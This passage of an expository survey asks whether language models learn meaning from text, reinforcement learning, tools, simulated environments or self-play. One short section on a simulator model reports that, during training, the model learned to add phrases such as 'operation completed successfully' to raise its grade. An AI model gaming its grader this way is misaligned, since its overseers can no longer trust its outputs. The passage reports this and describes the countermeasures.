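The main example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps larger than a house. Nobody has considered all these possible objects, but anyone who knows the word would recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards changed what "payment" could be, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. Some words, such as "justice", have no object to refer to, and others, such as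 "perpetual motion machine", could not have one. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used the terms without knowing that they referred to the same thing.

On this account, a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters already has part of the concept "stamp". The octopus lacks some parts of the concept "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but has others. It is in a similar position to people who talked about water before anyone knew its chemical composition.

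A critic can answer that a web of concepts must connect to the world somewhere. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes this point about inferentialism, a related theory that explains a sentence's meaning through the inferences it permits. Even in that theory, people must use some sentences in response to what they perceive, such as "this is a cat", and other sentences must lead them to act. Piantadosi and Hill concede part of this, treating reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role and allowing that perception and agency like ours may produce the richest understanding. Their argument therefore contradicts only the strong version of the critics' conclusion, that a text-only learner has no meaning at all.

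### Reference through a speech community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) assume that meaning requires reference and ask what reference requires. They imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks don't refer to anyone. They also imagine Luke, a logic student, who texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved it, but Luke has still made a claim about Peano, even though he has never met Peano and his only substantial belief about him is mistaken. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because a chain of uses runs from Peano through a community of speakers to the article Luke read.

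Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still say something false by calling an elm a beech. Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism to argue against the claim that a corpus contains only expressions. The words in a corpus have histories of use, which may determine what a model's words refer to even if the model has no access to those histories. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words refer to things.

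The argument fits awkwardly with conceptual role theory. Suppose a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, both populations would have drawn the same inferences from "water" while referring to different liquids, so inferences alone don't determine reference. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) goes further and calls it wrong-headed to look at a system's internal computation to find out what its words are about. A defender of text can combine the two theories by using roles to explain understanding and history to explain reference, but neither theory explains both.

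Critics can reply that a model does not belong to the speech community, or that it lacks the intention to use words as the community does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises the objection about intention. Luke can intend to refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him, so his ignorance does not show that intention is unnecessary. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a very light, implicit intention, of the kind a small child has, may be required, and they leave open whether models have it.

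They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words refer. But Izzy wants things and has someone to write to, and a model in pretraining has no wants and no reader, so the analogy is weaker than it looks. Reference is also a modest achievement, since a model whose words refer may still be very bad at advising someone who is being chased by a bear.

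### Communicative intent

Pavlick separates two demands that critics often merge: an intention to communicate and contact with the world. Pavlick challenges the first by citing the view that symbols get much or all of their meaning from their use in calculation. For example, someone might invent a notation to solve a problem and never show it to anyone, but the symbols would still mean something even though the inventor didn't intend to communicate with them. If this view is right, what a model's symbols mean depends on the computation that connects its inputs to its outputs.

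The view that text is enough denies that meaning is a relation to communicative intent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which is what a sentence means in general, from speaker meaning, which is what a person is trying to convey by uttering it. This distinction makes the denial easier to accept, because a learner could grasp the linguistic meaning of "the door was locked this morning" without knowing why a colleague mentioned it.

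The critic can reasonably reply that the inventor of the private notation already understood the problem, so the symbols may have got their meaning from that understanding. The critic can also reasonably say that a learner restricted to linguistic meaning would miss much of what people use language for. A defender can respond that text also contains evidence of writers' intentions, because a model that represents what a writer is trying to do should predict the writer's next words better. Pavlick thinks that arguments of this kind can't settle the matter and that researchers should examine what models represent.

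### Colours and directions

Colour was an early test case, since a text-only model has never seen any. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models that learn by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones. They took 330 colour samples that 51 people had named and placed them in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For 18 common colour words, they compared the distances in this space with the similarities between the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the words inside each model.

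The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. When the colour words appeared in simple sentences such as "the skirt is red", the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA reached 0.24 and 0.23. The correlation lost statistical significance when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. But fastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed vector, also scored 0.23. Text therefore carries some of the structure of colour, but BERT and ELECTRA recovered only a little of it, hardly more than fastText did.

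The results of a second test looked more impressive. A linear map from word vectors to colour coordinates explained far more of the variation in the real data than in shuffled data, with a difference of up to 0.78 on a scale where 1 means all the variation is explained. Part of that score may come from how people named the colour samples. Each sample's vector was an average of the vectors for its names, weighted by how many people chose each name, so samples that look alike got similar vectors regardless of what the model had learned from text. Simple word counts scored at least 0.70 on the same test.

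In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model that had seen how some words related to a simple world could work out how the other words in the set did. For directions, the world was a grid of zeros containing a single 1, and a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". For colours, it was a code giving amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt contained labelled examples of some words, and the test used others. In one colour test, the model saw the primary and secondary colours and 54 shades of pink and red, and then had to name navy blue.

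Many tables on the web pair colour names with codes, so a model might succeed from memory. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds. If someone points east and tells you it is north, you can still work out which way they would call south. A model that relies on the relations between words should do equally well in a rotated world, but should fail when the labels are assigned at random. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on words missing from its examples.

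| Words | True world | Rotated world | Random world | Guessing among the right kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Eight compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| 367 colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | below 1% |

Rotation made almost no difference, which is hard to explain by memorisation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes that the natural explanation is a learned representation of the structure of colour space. Still, GPT-3 was wrong most of the time, even with generous scoring that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". The four GPT-2 models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on the directions. Because the worlds were made of text, the experiment shows that GPT-3 could match one structure to another, but not that it could recognise a colour by sight.

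Later work reduced that last doubt. Pavlick describes an experiment that used a linear map to pass the output of an image-processing network into a text-only language model, which then wrote captions. Even when the image network had learned without language, the captions were roughly right, with mistakes such as calling a tennis racket a baseball bat.

### Maps and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Meta's Llama 2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of each name. They fitted a probe, a weighted sum of these activations, to predict latitude and longitude, and tested it on places they had held back. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than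 always guessing the average location.

The largest model scored 0.91 on places around the world and about 0.84 on the death years of historical figures, but only 0.36 on places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

A probe could score well even if the model represented only which country a place is in, because the probe could learn where each country lies and put every town at its centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with whole countries left out. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out of training. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others but in the wrong position.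 Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) weakened it further by repeating the analysis with static word vectors, which summarise which words occur near each other in a corpus but ignore word order and context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. Static vectors built for individual Wikipedia entries, which distinguish towns with the same name, matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on years of death. Llama 2's advantage over the averaged vectors came mostly from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within those groups, every method ordered items poorly.

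Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how such structure can come from word counts. The months of the year form a circle inside language models. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other, relative to how common each is, depends only on the time between them, so that March and May are related as June and August are. Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned from such counts vary as sines and cosines of the date. In the leading pair of coordinates, month number m then sits at a position proportional to

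(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

which traces a circle. The same reasoning covers historical years, which form a curve because they do not repeat, and locations on a map. The circle survived even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. Their explanation is that the season affects many other words as well, and those words still hold the months in place.

If simple counts recover a rough map, then the map is in the text, as defenders of the case for text say. But a successful probe then no longer shows that a model has built anything beyond word associations. Changing a representation and observing how the model's predictions change gives better evidence. In one such experiment that Pavlick reviews, researchers edited a model's stored facts so that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, and its predictions about Curie's professional achievements changed to match.

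### What can be proved

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) aims for a theorem rather than a story like the octopus. Its learner may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is a generous model of what text can offer. A large corpus contains many hints of this kind, because programmers write tests asserting that two expressions are equal and people tend to say things they believe. After a finite number of questions, the learner must represent each expression in a way that lets it judge correctly, in every context, whether two expressions are equal.

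Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can work out from text which expressions have the same value, if each expression's value is the same wherever it is valid. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and labels each expression with the position of the first string that has the same value. "2+2" and "4" then get the same label.

It can become impossible when values depend on context. Suppose a program checks whether a number n is below a hidden limit M, which may be infinite. The learner tries n = 5, 100 and 1,000, and each time the check has the same value as "True". M could be infinite or it could be 1,001, and the check at n = 2,000 would be true in the first case and false in the second. However many numbers the learner tries, an infinite limit and a limit just above the largest number tried both fit all the answers.

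The proof is sound, but it requires the learner to be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. If n had an upper bound, the learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten questions for numbers up to 1,000. Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version but say that they prove nothing about natural languages. Pavlick objects that a proof of this kind relies on treating meaning as reference. The proof is also hard to use as an argument for interaction, because a learner that could run the program would still see only finitely many results and would be equally unable to find M unless the environment revealed it.

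A later theorem supports the opposite conclusion. It comes from a 2022 paper by Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, *Entailment semantics can be extracted from an ideal language model*, which Mandelkern and Linzen cite. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The theorem shows that these relations can be extracted from a model that has learned the distribution of its text perfectly, assuming that the writers follow ordinary principles of communication. Entailment might affect which sentences appear together in such text. For example, someone who has just written "I bought a red car" will rarely add "I bought a car", because it tells the reader nothing new. Real writers repeat themselves and real models are imperfect, so this is also a result about an idealised case. It concerns relations between sentences, which a conceptual role theorist would count as meaning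 and Bender and Koller would not.

### The cost in data

None of this shows that models learn efficiently from text. Piantadosi and Hill acknowledge that the amount and format of a model's data differ from a child's. Pavlick defends language models only as possible models of adult understanding, and grants that neural networks need many orders of magnitude more training data than a person gets. Some researchers reply that training corresponds to evolution rather than childhood, but in 2023 Pavlick knew of no experiments relevant to that idea.

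*Language writ large* suggests how models might manage without the situated interaction that Beuls and Van Eecke consider essential. The models lack the sensory and motor contact that connects people's words to things, but language on a very large scale may contain constraints that make their output coherent. If so, a learner given only as many words as a child encounters might not see enough text for those constraints to help.

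A model already trained on a large amount of text may need little else. GPT-3 could name some unfamiliar colours after about sixty labelled examples. Patel and Pavlick propose adding grounding this way instead of learning it from scratch. The much smaller GPT-2 models gained far less from the same examples.

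## The case for text first and practice in environments afterwards

Patel and Pavlick propose adding grounding to a model already trained on a great deal of text, which is close to what developers now do. Training starts with text because it is an efficient source of language and broad knowledge. Practice in environments follows because text records people's successes and failures but never the model's own. This third camp agrees with the second that models learn most of what they learn about language from text, and with the first that some things have to be tried out.

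In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with a founder of reinforcement learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that imitating human text gives a model a reasonable way to approach problems. The model then sometimes gets the answer right, he says, and training on experience can build on those successes.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case for the second stage. They argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Imitation is also limited, because no corpus contains the theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. An agent that learns from its own interactions produces new data, and the data improves as the agent does.

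"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems in a formal language, as its main example. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated another hundred million by interacting with a proof checker, and then reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years instead of single conversations, to act through more than dialogue, and to plan by predicting what their actions will cause. They also want rewards to measure the consequences of an agent's actions. At present, an expert often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the expert doesn't appreciate. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from people who tasted the cake instead of a baker who read the recipe. For a user who wants to get fitter,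 the agent's reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user could correct the formula if it began to reward the wrong thing.

They also argue from history. An agent trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which an agent that only imitates them cannot do.

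This argument is about going beyond what people know. It doesn't imply that a model needs experience to learn English, and AlphaProof itself began with human proofs. AlphaProof is also an unusually favourable example, because a proof checker gives exact rewards. Heart rate is a much looser measure of health, and an agent could improve the measurement without helping the user, as in Beuls and Van Eecke's story of the shop staff and the door. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

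### Sutton's objection to starting with text

In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton denies that text prediction is a good place to start. Sutton argues that a model in pretraining has no goal because its predictions don't influence the tokens it predicts. Without a goal there is no right thing to say, so the model has no truth to check itself against. The model therefore can't gain prior knowledge this way, since a prior is an early belief that later evidence could confirm or correct.

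Patel replies that the actual next token corrects the model at every step. Sutton answers that this token shows what a person said, whereas a model of the world has to predict what will happen after the language model acts.

Pretraining has a ground truth about texts, and that truth carries some information about the world, as shown by the rough maps that researchers have recovered from language models. Experiments can measure whether this information speeds up later learning, which matters more than whether it should be called a "prior".

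Sutton's other argument is historical. In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues that methods built on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that improve with more computation. Sutton grants that starting from human knowledge need not do harm in principle, but says it always has in practice, and speculates that researchers become too attached to it. That is a prediction about researchers, and it does not identify anything in a text-trained model that would stop the model from learning by experience.

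By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sutton and his former student Javed, Sutton calls large language models an "amazing scientific breakthrough" in the skilful use of language, which he says makes up perhaps a quarter of intelligence. The main complaint is now that a model's parameters stop changing once people start using it. Javed does not object to any amount of pretraining, as long as learning continues afterwards. Both also distrust simulators that people build, because they think the world is vastly more complex than any program and engineers have to find and repair every mismatch. They would rather have agents learn their own.

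### The training loop

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. Some of the questions need two searches, the second of which depends on the first. To answer "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", the model has to find out who the director is before it can look up that person's nationality.

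1. The model reads the question and writes some reasoning, which begins an attempt.
2. It writes a search command. This is its action.
3. A program outside the model runs the search and adds the paragraphs it finds to the text in front of the model. The model can then search again, for up to five rounds.
4. The model writes an answer. A checker compares it with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
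5. After several attempts at the same question, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

For the last step Zhai and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation, which judges each attempt against the others in its group. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

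A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Suppose that four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and every reward is 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The procedure makes the tokens in the first and fourth attempts more likely and those in the second and third less likely. It normally skips the search results, because the model didn't write them. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

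The procedure also limits how far one group can move the model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a common form of the rule in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Training maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A, where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, A is its advantage, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2 and A is +1, raising the token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase this quantity.

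This is a crude way to assign credit, because every token in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, even tokens from a pointless search. Training needs many attempts to separate the useful steps from the useless ones.

The formula also shows why text comes first. If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds one time in ten will have at least one success in 57% of groups of eight. A model that succeeds one time in a thousand will have one in less than 1% of groups, and a new network producing random tokens would practically never find the nationality of a film director. Although pretraining lacks goals, it makes the first successes possible. Very easy early tasks might also do this, as Mikolov and colleagues intended with their kindergarten.

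### Tools as external resources

Giving language models search engines and code interpreters is the most direct answer to the complaint that they have nothing to consult outside their text. According to Silver and Sutton, models first learned to use such tools mainly from human examples, but developers of coding models now rely more on letting the model run its code and observe the result.

A search engine returns more text by other people, so a defender of Bender and Koller's strong claim can say that the octopus has merely tapped a second cable. An interpreter returns a result that nobody wrote in advance, and code that looks plausible but is wrong will still fail. A terminal in which a model edits files and runs programs therefore lets it act and get feedback, but gives it no partner and no perception of anything beyond text. The model can use it to check statements about programs, but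 not statements about physical objects such as cups.

Using a tool is also different from learning from it. When a model looks something up, the result is added to the text it is reading, but its parameters stay the same. Learning requires a parameter update like the one above, which changes the model's behavior even on questions it has never seen.

Zhai and colleagues measured both effects by varying how many rounds of searching the model could use. They tested it on 100 questions that each compare two things, such as two people, and so need two separate searches. Without the search tool, the original model solved almost none of them, even with 64 attempts at each. With the tool, it solved 82, and reinforcement learning raised that to 86. Nearly all of the improvement came from having the tool, which the model could already use by following instructions in its prompt. Giving the model a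 search engine changed nothing in the model itself, so it cannot have improved the model's English.

### Practice in simulated environments

Real environments are awkward to train in, because they need machines to run on and some actions can't be undone. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained a language model to simulate them. The model takes the history of an interaction and the agent's latest action, and predicts what the environment would return. For example, if the agent runs a script that needs too much memory, the model should produce the resulting error message.

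The training data includes more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven domains: calls to software tools, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Screens appear as text descriptions, not images. The model first learned to predict these records, then practised reasoning about them in writing. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which another model graded each prediction against what had happened. At one point the model being trained learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions because they raised its grade. The team countered this partly with automatic checks that such phrases could not influence.

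The first use of the resulting simulator is to give a separate agent practice. The table gives the agent's test scores out of 100. "Instructed" means the team told the simulator how to behave, for example to return incomplete results or occasional errors.

| Where the agent practised | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated digital workplaces, run by an ordinary Qwen model | Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | 65.4 | 66.7 |
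| The same workplaces, run by Qwen-AgentWorld | Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Simulated software tools, uninstructed | MCPMark (multi-step tool use) | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulated software tools, instructed | MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| A live search engine | WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 34.0 | 45.6 |
| Invented worlds, instructed | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |

One invented world contains a ranking of smartphones in 2029, with real brands but models that don't exist, so an agent can't answer questions about it from memory and has to search. The simulator was also instructed to leave full answers out of its search summaries. The agent that practised in it therefore learned to open whole pages, and its use of the page-reading tool rose from 2.5 to 4 times per task. The agent that practised on the live search engine often found what it needed in the summaries, and its use of the tool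 fell to 1.5 times per task.

These results don't show that simulation is better than reality in general, because the advantage may come from withholding answers, which an engineer could also program a live search tool to do. In the tool experiment, the simulator's instructions also included hidden details such as database contents, so the agent may have benefited as much from a more accurate simulator as from a more demanding one. The results do count against a strong reading of Sutton and Javed's objection. Qwen-AgentWorld scored only 38 out of 100 at imitating real search results, yet its invented worlds prepared an agent for the real web, so it may matter little whether the facts are true when an agent is learning how to search.

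The second use needs no separate simulator. The team used reinforcement learning to train an agent model only to predict what environments return. The model issued no commands of its own during this stage, but afterwards it did better as an agent on all seven tests. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on terminal tasks, from 64.5 to 67.9 on repairing real software, and from 62.3 to 71.3 on a function-calling test that had no counterpart in the training.

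One task shows how prediction might help. The model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it kept adjusting routes until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would check the recipient before any route, and it fixed the list of recipients. Across terminal tasks, the share of the model's explicit predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

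The comparison is only between the model before and after training. A third model with the same amount of reinforcement learning on something else would show how much of the gain depends on prediction. The Qwen Team describes some supporting evidence from another group, which found that making an agent predict terminal output during training roughly doubled its score on the same terminal test.

These scores measure success at tasks and, in some cases, accuracy in prediction, but not grammar. Keeping track of a file system through twenty commands resembles the boxes test of entity tracking, so it is reasonable to guess that the models improved in that part of functional competence, but nobody gave them the boxes test.

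### From games to reasoning

Games offer a harder test of whether practice carries over, because a game can be very unlike the tasks researchers later test the model on. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker, and a negotiation over trades. The same model plays both sides. The winning side gets 1, the losing side gets −1, and a draw gives both 0.

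One role in a game may be easier than the other, so the training procedure keeps a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracts it from the reward received. If the first player at tic-tac-toe has recently averaged +0.4 and the second player −0.4, a win counts as +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out any reasoning before they moved.

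The test score was an average over eight sets of exam questions, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. Liu and colleagues also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
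| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training by playing produced better results than training by imitation in every row of the table. The opponent also mattered, and training collapsed when the opponent made random moves. Against a fixed opponent, a version of Google's Gemini, the model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5% as it learned to exploit weaknesses, but its exam results improved less than under self-play, where the opponent improves at the same rate as the model.

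It is less clear what the models learned. The smallest model's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers subjects such as law and chemistry, rose from 47.2 to 58.5. Tic-tac-toe doesn't teach these subjects, so the model must have been making better use of what it had already read, perhaps by working through the options before answering. The last two models in the table had already been through fine-tuning that teaches such habits, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Many other kinds of fine-tuning might therefore have produced part of the large gains.

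Liu and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning to look for specific habits. Late in training, the trained model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. The overlap fits the idea that habits carried over from games, though it can't show that the games caused them.

*Stratagem* (2026) argues that this kind of training has a weakness because a reward for winning reinforces tricks peculiar to one game as much as general reasoning. It adds a reward for reasoning that looks abstract enough to transfer, and reports its largest gains on competition mathematics. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026) placed a solved visual game in the prompt before a visual problem from real life, and accuracy fell by 1.34 points on average. Models that were good at the games also tended to be good at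 the real problems, so a correlation between two skills is poor evidence that practising one improves the other.

SPIRAL improved formal reasoning and the use of world knowledge, which Mahowald and colleagues class as parts of functional competence. These gains extend beyond success at the games themselves, but they are not evidence of better grammar or a better grasp of what words mean.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

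If tic-tac-toe helps a model use chemistry it already knew, reinforcement learning may do this everywhere, making existing abilities more reliable without adding any. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

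where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For the earlier group of four attempts with two successes, pass@1 is 0.5 and pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83.

A made-up case shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 5%, and training changes these figures to 80% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 7.5% to 40%. But with a hundred attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

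Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them once each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after it when given 128 attempts at each. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard problems, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

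More reliable answers are still useful, since few users will read 128 attempts to find a good one. But the finding weakens the claim that practice gives a model something text could not. However, Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might do more than the training they studied, which mostly consists of writing one long answer and receiving one reward.

One reply is that the result depends on which problems a model practises. This is hard to check with public models because nobody knows exactly what they were trained on. For *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. Pretraining covered problems with two to ten steps. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved the success rate of single attempts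 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems with up to 20 steps. The gains vanished when the practice problems were too easy or too hard.

They also varied the setting of the stories, as one might replace animals in a zoo with teachers in a school. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to it. At 1% it succeeded, even on 20-step problems, although pretraining had included only two-step problems in that setting. The exact thresholds are specific to these small models, but the pattern is good support for putting text first, because practice extended the model's skills to a new setting only when pretraining had covered that setting enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement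 Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its initial abilities, given a suitable sequence of tasks.

The other reply concerns interaction itself. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training their search model created new capabilities. They gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that need two linked searches. The original model solved 77 questions at least once, and the trained model solved 81. The trained model was slightly worse on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but it improved relative to the original as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern.

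The evidence for this is thin. After training, the model solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved. If training had made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On mathematics problems that the training did not cover, the model gained three answers and lost three. The evidence that practice beats imitation is stronger. A model that learned from correct worked examples for the same 200 training questions solved 73. Its results differed from those of the model that had practised on ten questions, and the model that had practised solved nine of those ten.

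Zhai and colleagues' explanation is also close to the view they reject. They say training shifts the model towards strategies it already had, and mostly improves how it uses the paragraphs it finds. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new strategy. A strategy that a model would try once in ten thousand attempts could be called new or "already there", and a test with 64 attempts can't distinguish a strategy that rare from one the model lacks.

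### How far the gains spread

The remaining worry is that practice helps mainly with whatever the model practised. In *OS-Wizard*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 10,919 recordings of stronger models working in desktop programs, mostly specialised ones, and fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model to imitate the recorded actions. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 64.1% on a test of scientific software, slightly above the human figure of 59.8%, but only from 39.1% to 42.9% on a test of general desktop tasks. Even that small gain may not be transfer, because almost a third of the training examples came from general-purpose programs. The model also learned by copying other models' actions, so the result is about passive data rather than practice.

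Practice through reinforcement learning has a better record, at least among related tasks. When the Qwen Team ran the final stage of training on terminals alone, predictions about software engineering improved by 11.5 points, about web search by 11.8 and about tool calls by 5.0. But all four are text-based work on computers. Gains were also uneven within a single test, MCPMark, where the agent that practised with instructed simulated tools improved on the database and file sections but not on the GitHub section or one of the two browser sections.

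Transfer to more distant tasks is rarer. Zhai and colleagues' model solved 84 out of 100 mathematics problems both before and after learning to search, so the training neither helped nor measurably harmed it there. Imitation did more harm in the same study. It reduced the average number of different search sequences that the model tried over 64 attempts at a question from 40 to 15, whereas reinforcement learning raised it to 45. Imitating games also lowered the average exam score of the strongest model in SPIRAL. Reinforcement learning can cause the same kind of loss, as in the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed.

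These experiments counted correct answers, games won and tasks completed, so they would not have detected any harm to language ability. An agent that repairs programs could have become better or worse at inflecting invented verbs without any change in its score. Tests of such language skills are more common in small studies, where models act in household, grid and science simulators or learn from a teacher model.

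## Whether observation can teach the effects of action

A model in pretraining reads about many actions, but other people chose all of them. Sutton objected that a model of the world has to predict what happens after the model itself acts. Text can replace practice only if some records of other people's actions can teach this, and if text is one of those records. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies how to learn what causes what, has exact answers to parts of this problem.

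### Seeing and doing

P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where someone observes X. P(Y | do X) is the probability of Y when someone sets X, overriding whatever would normally determine it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls this the difference between seeing and doing. A doctor who infers a disease from a symptom relies on seeing, while predicting whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about doing.

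Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. The people in a house run the heater on 90% of cold days and 10% of mild ones. The table gives the share of days on which they are comfortable.

| | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 60% | 20% |
| Mild day | 95% | 90% |

The heater helps in both kinds of weather. Now suppose a learner has a log of the heater and of people's comfort, but not of the weather. Out of 1,000 days, the heater is on for 450 cold days and 50 mild ones, and off for 50 cold days and 450 mild ones. The log therefore gives

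P(comfort | on) = 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.635

P(comfort | off) = 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.83.

The heater looks harmful because it runs mostly on cold days. Someone who sets it without regard to the weather will have it on for as many mild days as cold ones, so

P(comfort | do on) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775

P(comfort | do off) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55.

Turning the heater on raises comfort by 22.5 percentage points, although it appears from the log to lower comfort by 19.5 points. Both calculations use the same four figures from the table and differ only in how much weight they give to cold days. The weather is a confounder, which means it affects both the action and the outcome.

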